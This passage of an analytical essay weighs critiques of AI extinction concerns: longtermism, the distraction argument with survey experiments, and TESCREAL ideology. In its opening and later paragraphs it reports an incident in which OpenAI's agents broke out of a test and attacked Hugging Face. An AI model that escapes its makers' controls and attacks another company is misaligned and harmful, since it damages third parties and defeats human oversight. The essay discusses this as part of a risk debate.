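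Newton answers three objections. Some people told him the attack was a marketing stunt, and he replies that OpenAI had lost control of its models, harmed a partner and failed to notice for days. He admits that a company might profit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' brilliance, but doubts that the gain could outweigh the damage. The timing supports him, since Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Others told him there was nothing to fear because software has no intentions. Newton replies that OpenAI can be fully responsible for its models without fully controlling them. A third group said the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. He answers that the victim of a break-in won't much care where the burglar got the idea, and that if the models were imitating those stories, we should worry more.

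These are good answers to the people he quotes, but those people are social network users, most of them under nicknames, and he doesn't show that scholars said the same things. His comparison with climate denial also goes too far, because people who deny global warming reject measurements. There are measurements of what AI agents can do, but nothing comparable for extinction risk, on which experts disagree enormously. Newton is extrapolating when he says that a model able to break out of its cage "will soon be able to do a lot more", so a sceptic can accept everything he reports about July and still reject that prediction.

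Newton is also impatient with arguments about words, which he sees as a way of avoiding the subject. The critics' best answer is that the choice of words affects what officials do. If officials believe that a machine rebelled, they may look for ways to restrain machines. If they believe that a company ran a dangerous experiment without proper supervision, they can fine the company, inspect it or make it liable. The wording is therefore worth arguing about, and scholars who do so aren't in denial.

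That answer supports the critics' views on responsibility and priorities, but not the claim that systems without understanding can't get out of control. A critic who still thinks extinction very improbable therefore needs another reason, perhaps that such incidents will stay small, that people will keep catching them in time, or that nobody will connect such systems to anything that could kill on a large scale.

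## The critique of longtermism and the claim of distraction

Some critics attack the moral reasoning of people who fear extinction, rather than their claims about what AI systems can do. They say these people multiply a tiny chance of disaster by a vast number of future lives, and that the result makes everyone alive today look unimportant. This reasoning comes from longtermism. The critique mainly supports claim (c), that extinction deserves less attention than present harms, but some writers go further and treat the faults of longtermism as a reason to disregard the danger.

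### The longtermist calculation

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the best-known case for longtermism in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argued that many of our actions matter most for their effects more than a hundred years from now. Their argument starts from the number of people who may one day live. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. If at least ten billion people live in each century, that makes 10¹⁷ lives. Greaves and MacAskill then assume only a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts that long, which leaves an expected 10¹⁴ future lives, or a hundred trillion.

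They combine this number with a moral premise that Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley set out in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. It holds that how much something matters doesn't depend on when it happens, so a death in the year 5000 is as bad as a death tomorrow.

The effects of most good deeds fade over the centuries, but extinction is permanent, so preventing it affects everyone who would have lived afterwards. If N people would live in the future if humanity survived, lowering the probability of extinction by Δp has an expected benefit of Δp × N lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the expected benefit is a million lives, so they value this reduction as highly as saving a million people.

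Nick Bostrom, whose papers of the early 2000s defined existential risk, used much larger populations, including people simulated on computers. He assumed a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ such lives would exist, and concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was worth far more than saving a billion people.

Longtermists disagree about how much follows from sums like these. Greaves and Tarsney say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

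### Why present harms always lose

The most widely read attack came from Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who then published as Phil Torres. Torres had written a book defending the general idea, but wrote two essays against it in 2021. The first, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs, begins with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. He had said that climate change wouldn't be an existential risk unless warming became self-sustaining. Torres attributes the remark to longtermist reasoning, in which climate change may kill or displace enormous numbers of people, but the loss is small compared with the total value of humanity's future if humanity recovers and fills the galaxy.

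Torres makes the point with a choice between lifting a billion living people out of extreme poverty and benefiting a tiny fraction of the people who might one day live in our part of the universe. Bostrom had estimated that future population at 10²³, so even 0.00000000001 per cent of it is ten billion people, and the calculation favours them over the billion living in poverty. Torres also imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that raises by a tiny amount the probability that 10¹⁴ people will one day exist. By their own figures the buttons are equal in value, so the two philosophers would have to toss a coin.

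The essay also quotes Nick Beckstead, a longtermist who helped direct grants in the field. He wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more. In the second essay, *Against longtermism*, Torres called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres feared that people who put humanity's cosmic potential above everything else would become willing to let living people come to harm.

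Longtermists complained that Torres had quoted them selectively. One reply, *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, concerns Bostrom's statement that priorities "one, two, three and four" should all be to reduce existential risk. Torres left out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing the priorities of someone who wants to maximise total welfare, and readers who aren't utilitarians needn't share them. Torres also claimed that Bostrom's figures make it right to sacrifice billions of people, but this doesn't follow from the figures alone, because a person may think one outcome is better than another and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

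The objection about the two buttons is harder to answer, because it uses Greaves and MacAskill's own numbers. Müller and Spielkamp make the objection in a general form in an AlgorithmWatch position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They point out that once someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance by an almost endless series of generations, no benefit to living people alone can compete. They conclude that the longtermist and the campaigner against present harms can't have a real conversation, because the longtermist's method settles the ranking in advance.

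This objection is sound against anyone who does the calculation with no limit on the size of N. Müller and Spielkamp describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and a world that can't cooperate fails to deal with a threat to its existence. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as AI that escapes control, and that longtermists neglect it because it's harder to model. They admit that the claim needs empirical research. If they're right, longtermists have reason, on their own view, to care about wrongful arrests and rigged elections.

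### False precision

The calculation also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Müller and Spielkamp distinguish the probability that a coin lands heads, which anyone can check by tossing it repeatedly, from the probability of human-level AI by some date, which researchers estimate by asking experts. Using both in the same formula makes the experts' opinions look like measurements.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised the same objection from inside the field. When they wrote *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they say dominates the study of existential risk. It combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of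 well-being, and transhumanism, which values turning people into something more than human.

In the version they republished in 2024, Cremer and Kemp illustrate the trouble with expected value using a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims to be a wizard promises a man a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he multiplies the tiny chance that the wizard is real by so many happy days, the expected value is high enough that he should hand over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent way out. Longtermists usually reply that the probability of disaster from AI is far from tiny, but Cremer and Kemp think this avoids the question of what to do when a probability really is tiny.

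The result of the longtermist calculation depends heavily on its inputs. If the chance that humanity lasts a billion years is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the estimate falls from a million lives to a thousand. The reduction in extinction risk is even harder to know. A grant to a laboratory might lower the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million, have no effect, or raise it by making powerful systems easier to build. No experiment could detect a difference that small in an event that can happen only once.

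Cremer and Kemp also explain why such methods might lead people to rank AI as the greatest danger. Climate scientists have abundant data that limit what they can plausibly predict. Predictions about superintelligent systems have no such limits because nobody has built one, and a scenario that nobody can rule out may seem more alarming than a well-understood hazard. Cremer and Kemp say that researchers who look for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten, against one in a thousand for climate change. They say he relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers that is a doubtful guide to whether AI is an existential risk.

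This is a good reason to distrust the ranking. But a poorly founded estimate can be too low as well as too high, so the criticism doesn't show that the danger from AI is small.

### Rights and the choice of a future

A more basic objection is to the kind of moral reasoning that the formula permits. Many people think that a right limits what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain. Detroit police wronged Porcha Woodruff when they arrested her because of a false face match, and a benefit to someone else doesn't cancel that wrong. Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermists discount such claims because they're hard to quantify, and that the resulting calculation looks neutral because everyone agrees that extinction is bad.

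The longtermist picture of a good future also depends on disputed values. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently stops intelligent life from reaching "technological maturity", the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, and this definition would count both that future and nuclear annihilation as catastrophes. They doubt that most people would agree. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts only by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of those. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the minority view might still be correct, but they think it unwise to let a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone should run.

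Critics of longtermism also fear the measures that might be taken to prevent extinction. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a launch. A government that believed it was preventing extinction could justify almost anything, and Bostrom himself has discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible way to protect against dangerous inventions. This is a serious argument about how to respond to extinction risk, and it would carry more weight if the risk were large, since frightened people accept stronger measures.

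### From a bad argument to no danger

Several critics have used longtermism's failings to argue against the fear of extinction itself, including the *Stochastic Parrots* team in their reply to the pause letter. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary describes how longtermists try to calculate the probability of extinction from AI, engineered pathogens, climate change and nuclear war, and calls the emphasis on such dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging". She criticises the emphasis without denying the dangers. But if the emphasis on extinction depended entirely on longtermism, her criticism would also make it a mistake to worry much about nuclear war, which people feared long before longtermism existed.

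Extinction from AI would kill everyone now alive, which is enough to make it terrible without counting future people. So even if it is unsound to multiply a small probability of extinction by a vast future population, it doesn't follow that the risk doesn't matter. That conclusion wrongly assumes that people worry about extinction only because of this calculation.

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 per cent. There are about 8 billion people, so the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. That is twice the figure of 40 million that Torres gives for the civilian dead of the Second World War. No future people, simulated minds or distant galaxies enter the sum, and nobody needs to be a utilitarian to think that a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster deserves attention. The result changes in proportion to the probability:

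| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among 8 billion living people |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 800 million |
| 1 per cent | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

Counting only living people makes a great difference at the bottom of the table. Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-a-hundred-million cut in extinction risk would save an expected million lives if we count future people, but only 80 if we don't. Someone who rejects longtermism has no reason to spend a fortune on such a cut, but has good reason to support a measure that lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, which would save an expected 8 million people.

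This calculation also avoids much of what Torres, Müller and Spielkamp object to. Eighty million expected deaths over a century come to 800,000 a year, which is a large number, but not so large that we can ignore malaria, poverty or wrongful arrest. Extinction risk is then one very serious danger among others, and people can compare it with them in the usual way, by asking how much a given effort would achieve.

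Cremer and Kemp make the same distinction, arguing that there is a strong case that people with many different values should care about extinction, but no compelling case that those people should also accept longtermism. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. They therefore want researchers to study the causes and probability of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future.

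### Is the 1 per cent itself unfounded?

Critics can answer that the 1 per cent is arbitrary. Müller and Spielkamp do so by citing Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that there are no similar past events from which to calculate such a probability. If the 1 per cent is arbitrary, so is the figure of 80 million deaths that the worked example derives from it.

This is the critics' best reply. It makes the dispute about probability rather than ethics, so longtermism no longer matters. It also supports claim (b), which counts against an estimate of "close to zero" as much as against one of 1 per cent.

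Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low estimates need particular care. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is right. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a critic has a seemingly good argument that AI has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. If there is a one in ten chance that the argument contains a mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of extinction if it does, the overall probability of extinction is about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred thousand times higher than the critic's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the critic is wrong. Ord and his co-authors used the Large Hadron Collider as their test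 case, asking how much physicists' calculations that the particle accelerator had only a minute chance of causing a disaster could be worth if one of them was flawed.

The formula also lowers high estimates. Someone with an argument that AI will probably kill everyone should be less confident because the argument may be flawed, especially if it has many steps. A critic can also fairly say that the one in a thousand in the example is as arbitrary as the 1 per cent was. The formula shows only that a single argument can't justify an estimate very near zero, and the number it produces isn't trustworthy.

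The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, proposes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics can object that this rule also favours the man with the wizard's story, since he could always promise a larger reward. To meet that difficulty, Cremer and Kemp suggest that a danger should have to be plausible, with a mechanism people can examine, before it gets much money or attention.

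Everything then depends on whether AI passes the threshold. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp thought the account of how AI would cause extinction was "far from complete", and they cited strong disagreement among experts. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and attacked another company. It is therefore no longer only speculation that a system could evade its makers' controls, but the incident doesn't explain how a system would get from breaking into a company's servers to killing everyone.

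### What these critics say about AI itself

Torres's essays are hard to use as evidence that AI is safe, because Torres doesn't argue that it is. In Current Affairs, Torres complains that longtermists rank AI above climate change and poverty, and that they expect a friendly superintelligence to solve all the other problems. Torres compares that hope to a religious belief in salvation. A person can find the hope absurd and still fear what would happen if companies tried to build a superintelligence.

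Torres has also opposed building AGI. According to the encyclopedia article *Émile P. Torres*, Torres wrote for the Future of Life Institute before 2017, came to oppose its optimism about technology and argued for a moratorium on developing AI. The article also repeats Torres's claim that the institute then forced them out and deleted their writing from its website. In 2024 Torres and Gebru published the paper that made TESCREAL, their acronym for seven movements behind the pursuit of AGI, widely known. They urged researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to work on well-defined tasks whose safety they could test. Their reasons go well beyond extinction, so the recommendation doesn't show how probable Torres thinks extinction is. It does show that rejecting longtermism is compatible with wanting to halt AGI. Citing Torres doesn't support claim (a), that extinction by AI is very improbable,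 because Torres was arguing about something else.

Müller and Spielkamp write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously as well as current ones, and they want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". They object to treating AGI as the only subject worth discussing. They are sometimes harsher, as when they write of money going to "imagined catastrophes", and they choose to work on problems that are already visible. But they accept the moral claim that future people matter, and distinguish it from the mathematics that longtermists attach to it.

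Cremer and Kemp open their paper by calling the study of global catastrophes "vital", and they ask why researchers who believe that technology is the main source of extinction risk so rarely propose stopping it. They think this is partly because techno-utopian longtermists need advanced technology to reach the future they want. Ord, for instance, recommends research on making AGI safe, although he accepts that slowing its development could reduce the risk. Cremer and Kemp would have him consider moratoria and citizen surveys. On this point, their critique of longtermism leads to stricter control of AI than many longtermists proposed at the time.

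### The distraction argument

Claim (c) often comes with the causal claim that talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from the harms AI already causes. Researchers expressed this worry well before the letters of 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that misplaced fears about AI could divert effort from its present effects. A scholar in the arts and humanities interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that Bostrom's stories were easy to talk about but that this didn't make them the greatest risk.

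The argument reached its largest audience in June 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors had two main objections to stories of all-powerful machines. They thought the stories encouraged countries to race one another, which brought companies investment and weakened demands for regulation, and that they let a narrow group of executives and technologists run the discussion. The editorial ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks". Price objected to this contrast in *Big bang, low bar* because, under his rule, an unlikely risk can still be actual and worth discussing.

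Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument from the editorial and similar writing so that they could test it. They begin with the premise that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate public discussion of policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets companies steer the public discussion towards future risks;
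- it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on possible future systems.

They add a second premise, that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts people from dealing with present harms. Together the premises imply that such talk does distract people. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this argument unsupported.

They accept that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, and the timing supports this, since ChatGPT appeared months before the letters. They also note that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. The warnings may have excited some investors, but nobody has shown how much of the money came from that.

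Executives have a great deal of influence over AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives are influential in most industries, and that tobacco and energy companies usually used their influence to play down dangers. Academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. These points weaken the claim that talk of extinction gave executives their influence, though executives may still have found the subject useful once they had it. Müller and Spielkamp think it suits them, because a company can earn a reputation for responsibility by funding research into superintelligence, which threatens no current product, while avoiding questions about harms it could be liable for today.

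Swoboda and colleagues' paper offers thin evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. It mentions that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini program "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. It also mentions that OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about risks. The Google case shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing harm when customers notice it. The OpenAI case suggests that the company wanted less discussion of risk in general. Neither case rules out that these companies prefer to discuss distant risks when legislators ask about current harms.

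The evidence on politicians is better. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes (realistic faked images or recordings) and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected partly that it overlooked smaller models, which might prove just as dangerous. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The British government did concentrate on extreme risks at its 2023 AI Safety Summit, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with worldwide dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears about human existence distract them, while accepting that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. These examples show that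 politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues answer that fear of a large risk may make people take smaller ones more seriously, and that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about bias might spend a research budget on removing prejudiced text from training data, which someone worried about loss of control might think useless. A parliament also has a limited number of sitting days. The distraction argument is strongest where one body has to divide a fixed budget or timetable, but it lacks evidence as a general claim about public debate.

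### What the survey experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim of distraction on members of the public. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, balanced the samples for political views and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

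Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, a second read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

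In the June experiment, all groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the possible impact of the two about equally. The existential headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, compared with the control group.

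The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In February they slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In May, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result fell just short of statistical significance. When they asked again in June with a larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

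This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or job losses. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks isn't "automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, was less careful. He wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had checked the claim of distraction "and the claim simply is not true". The paper's title can be read that way, but the experiments don't fully support that conclusion. They measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines, and some of the mixed results leave room for a small effect.

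The experiment also differs from the situation that worries the critics. It compares people who read about extinction with a control group that read nothing. In practice, a newspaper story about extinction may replace one about a faulty welfare algorithm, so that readers never learn of the algorithm. Hoes and Gilardi could have found no change in attitudes to present harms even if newspapers had stopped reporting on them.

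Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, argue in a preprint that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction don't easily distract the public from present harms, and campaigners against extinction have reason to talk about those harms themselves. Scholars have nonetheless kept repeating the distraction critique. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, published seven months after Hoes and Gilardi's paper, cites the critique as an established objection to dramatic stories about AI.

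The experiments provide no direct evidence about funding or legislation. Their participants were Prolific users, not grant-makers or legislators, whose decisions depend on lobbying, donors and party rivalry as well as personal concern. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research. They also report that its fellowship scheme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI in 2023 and 2024.

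These facts show that people worried about existential risk had wealth and access. Whether they took anything away from work on present harms depends on what would have happened otherwise. Open Philanthropy's donors chose AI safety from a list that included pandemic preparedness, so if the foundation had never taken up AI, its money might have gone to vaccines rather than to audits of hiring software. In that case, AI safety would have diverted money from protecting people against disease. The effect the critics describe is more likely to show up in how legislators spend their time, because the same few committees and their staff handle AI bills on both existential risk and present harms. A researcher could compare how many hours they spent on each before and after the spring of 2023, and how many bills on present harms they dropped for lack of time.

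## The critique of Silicon Valley ideology

Some critics see longtermism, a recent philosophical view, as the latest form of a set of beliefs about technology that many people in Silicon Valley have held for decades. They think that learning where those beliefs came from will make readers trust them less. Their argument is mostly historical, and it mainly supports claim (d), that talk of extinction serves companies or an ideology. Some people also treat it as a reason to think the danger isn't real.

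### The Californian Ideology

In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described how the internet's promoters at the time combined the hippies' distrust of authority with an entrepreneur's faith in free markets. These promoters expected computer networks to make everybody freer and richer without help from government. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money had paid for much of the early internet. As Uluorta and Quill (2022) explain in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, Barbrook and Cameron thought these beliefs were rooted in technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it.

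The word "ideology" has a Marxist history here. Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, interviewed Barbrook, who had drawn on Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*. In the Marxist tradition, an ideology is a set of ideas that people hold because it suits their position in society, so explaining where someone's ideas came from is already a way of criticising them.

Fred Turner, a historian of media at Stanford, told the story in more detail in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). The book follows Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for young Americans leaving the cities to live in communes. Many of them hoped to change society with tools and new ways of thinking instead of politics, and Brand's circle later attached the same hope to personal computers and the internet. They expected networked computers to spread and society to become equal and decentralised.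 Billions of people now carry a networked computer, but the equal and decentralised society did not arrive. The same people made both predictions, so nobody in 1995 could have worked out which one to believe from who made them.

### Seven movements and their ancestry

Gebru and Torres brought this kind of criticism to AI in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argued that so many companies want to build AGI because the goal came from seven overlapping movements. At a public event in 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained why they needed an acronym. Whenever they mentioned Nick Bostrom, they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, was close to a leading Cosmist, had ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped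 found longtermism. They needed equally long lists for other people.

The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online digest of the paper.

| Movement | Central belief | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something more than human | The word dates from 1957, the organised movement from the late 1980s |
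| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will bring a sudden break in human history | The word dates from 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern form) | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
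| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should decide how to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions | Oxford, late 2010s |

Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements to eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling heredity. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. California forcibly sterilised people it judged "unfit" from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. The main link between eugenics and the movements is the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Huxley thought that humanity could transcend itself by controlling the mechanisms of heredity.

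Older eugenicists tried to influence who had children, so any change would take generations. Since genetic engineering arrived, their successors have talked of improving individuals directly, by personal choice. They say this has nothing to do with the old movement's prejudices, but Gebru and Torres find that claim dubious, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. Their evidence includes a 1996 Extropian mailing list on which leading members ranked races by intelligence. They also quote Carla Zoe Cremer, co-author of *Democratising Risk*, on an internal scoring system in effective altruism that took points off candidates with an IQ of 100. At the Truthdig event, Torres added that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his claims about race and IQ.

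The evidence for this ancestry is strongest for transhumanism. Effective altruism began with a concern for global poverty, and is connected to Huxley mostly through people who later moved between the groups. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, dates the whole movement to the early 1990s and also traces it to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. The racist messages and the IQ scores are evidence about attitudes within these communities, and they are equally objectionable whether or not the movement descends from Huxley.

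The evidence about money is easier to check. Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, gave more than $1.6 million to an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to prepare for superintelligent AI. Thiel also invested in DeepMind, whose founders had approached him at his mansion after a conference called the Singularity Summit. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind too. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist and cryptocurrency trader who later went to prison for fraud.

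These payments show that people with such beliefs helped to start the companies that now lead the field. They explain less about why the race continues. Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI by 2023, far more than any of these donors, and the hope of profit is enough to explain that investment. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't share the seven ideologies, or even know about them. But they claim that the ideologies still drive the race, because the people who set its goals believe in them.

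### Building a field and selling a goal

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in the same issue of *First Monday*, examines how belief in the danger spreads through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that the field is founded on ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and that its recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get advice from an organisation that ranks it among the world's most pressing problems, win a prize for work on it, and then find a job in a safety team. Pollsters may later count her as an expert who thinks the danger is serious.

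AI safety attracts people who already believe in the danger, so the number of believers in the field is not a reliable guide to whether the danger is real. Other fields attract believers too. Most malaria researchers thought malaria was a serious disease before they began to study it, and other people can still check their findings. Ahmed and her co-authors study what people in AI safety do now, which a history of the field's ideas can't show.

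The AI Now Institute asked in 2025 who gains when companies promise AGI. Its researchers call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve everything seems to deserve priority over everything else. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed concern about AI's energy use by arguing that people are bad at cooperating to stop climate change and that AGI has a better chance of solving it. The institute's researchers reply that this makes a political problem look like a technical one. They also cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Fear of Japan and hopes of military advantage helped to justify the programme, which failed by its own standards.

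The institute's researchers also blame warnings of extinction, which they say make flawed systems look all-powerful, support the idea of an arms race with China, and leave politicians with a choice between speeding up and slowing down. They compare this to how trying to suppress a photograph makes more people look at it. A danger that looks enormous may well frighten governments into a race, as nuclear weapons did. The researchers claim that the warnings have led more people to adopt AI, but they give no figures.

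AI Now's researchers call this picture of AGI a mythology and argue that the public overestimates current systems. They cite a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey asked about only one route to AGI, so it doesn't rule out others. The institute's researchers also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test of closed questions. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Closed questions are still a poor guide to whether a system can cure cancer, but it was easier to call the models shallow in early 2025.

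### When an origin counts against a belief

Histories like these can be accurate without settling whether the danger is real. Suppose a car's fuel gauge is stuck at "full". It would read "full" whatever was in the tank, so a driver who finds out that it's stuck should ignore it. But she shouldn't conclude that the tank is empty, since she may have filled it that morning.

Beliefs can work in the same way. If a person would have held a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that she holds it is no evidence for it. Let D mean that the danger is real and B mean that a particular person believes in it. Then

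P(D | B) / P(not D | B) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(B | D) / P(B | not D)].

The last fraction measures how much her belief counts as evidence of the danger. If her community would have convinced her with a probability of 0.8 whether or not the danger is real, the fraction is 1, and someone who put the danger at 1 per cent before hearing her opinion should leave it there. If the probability is 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.4 when it isn't, the estimate rises to about 2 per cent. Her belief would lower the estimate only if she were more likely to believe in the danger when it didn't exist than when it did. A successful argument from origin therefore returns the estimate to what it was before we heard her, and doesn't support claim (a), that extinction by AI is very improbable.

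Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the *genetic fallacy*. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who extended his methods, were eugenicists too. AI ethics researchers use these methods to detect racial bias in software. Nobody thinks an audit of a face-recognition system is worthless because Galton invented part of the mathematics, since anyone can check the mathematics.

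The origin of a belief matters most when we have only the believer's word for it. If a technology executive gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction and no reasons, it's sensible to ask about his social circle and commercial interests. If he gives an argument, we can examine that instead, though knowing its history can still help us see where it might be wrong. For example, a community that prizes IQ may assume too easily that intelligence leads to power.

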